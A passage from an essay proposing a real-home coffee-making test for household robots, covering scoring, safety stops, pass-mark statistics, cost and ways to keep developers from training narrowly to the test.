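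An attempt succeeds if it passes two checks. Three tasters, who don't know which attempt produced the cup, compare it with the owner's note. Two reviewers then check the recordings to confirm that the stove and tap are off, the refrigerator is closed, nothing is broken and any spill is gone. The organisers also record the time, the cost, the number of questions and the step at which each failure began, but an attempt that produces no coffee fails regardless of these measurements.

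A trained person follows the robot with an emergency stop and a written list of reasons to use it, such as the robot touching a person or carrying boiling water towards someone. A stopped attempt counts as a failure, and a second serious incident ends the test. In RoboColosseum, evaluators stopped one policy for safety after a single trial and scored the 24 trials that never took place as zero. This rightly keeps a dangerous policy from ranking well, but the resulting success rate is based on one observed trial. When a test ends early, "stopped as unsafe after nine homes" would be a more accurate result to report than a percentage.

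With one scored attempt by the robot per home, the results are close to independent. A pass mark of 90 out of 100 separates good robots from mediocre ones fairly well. A robot that would succeed in 95% of such homes passes about 99% of the time, and one that would succeed in 80% passes less than 1% of the time. The organisers can stop after the 11th failure because the robot can no longer pass. The mark of 90 is arbitrary, so the organisers should check it against the people's results. If strangers working by hand succeed in only 85 homes, the mark is too high for a test of ordinary human ability. The operator's results help to separate the machine's failures from the controller's, as in the dishwasher example.

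Before the first attempt, the organisers publish the rules, and the developer gives up any right to block the results. After the test, the organisers publish every recording (with faces blurred), the control logs, the owners' notes, the practice record, the costs, all scores, and the reason for each stopped or repeated attempt.

### Cost, repeatability and training to the test

Such a test would be expensive but feasible. If one home takes a two-person crew a day and costs $1,000 in wages, transport and payment to the owner, 100 homes would cost about $100,000, plus the robot and computing. That $100,000 is 1% of the prize money in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE. Four crews could finish in five weeks. RoboColosseum worked at more than 100 sites in about six weeks, although moving a large robot through private homes would be slower. Weak robots would cost much less to test, since one that succeeds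 half the time reaches its 11th failure after about 22 homes. Developers could run a cheap trial in simulation first and enter only if it went well.

Although nobody can recreate 100 private kitchens, other researchers can check the result by drawing another 100 homes by the same rules. If the robot's true success rate is 90%, the two results will usually agree to within about 8 points. Testing in new homes is also a harder check than returning to the old ones, because it would expose a result that depended on a lucky set of kitchens. To compare two robots, the organisers can take both to each home on the same day.

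Developers will train for a test that brings publicity. Drawing new homes each time stops them from learning the kitchens, but not from building a robot that can only make coffee. The organisers can therefore add a second chore in every home, drawn by lot after the developers have handed over their robots. It might be feeding the cat, finding a lost glove or packing a lunch. Strangers and teleoperators do the same chore, so its difficulty is known. If the robot makes coffee in 92 homes but manages the second chore in only 15, while the teleoperator manages it in 85, the robot's success with coffee is weak evidence of general ability.
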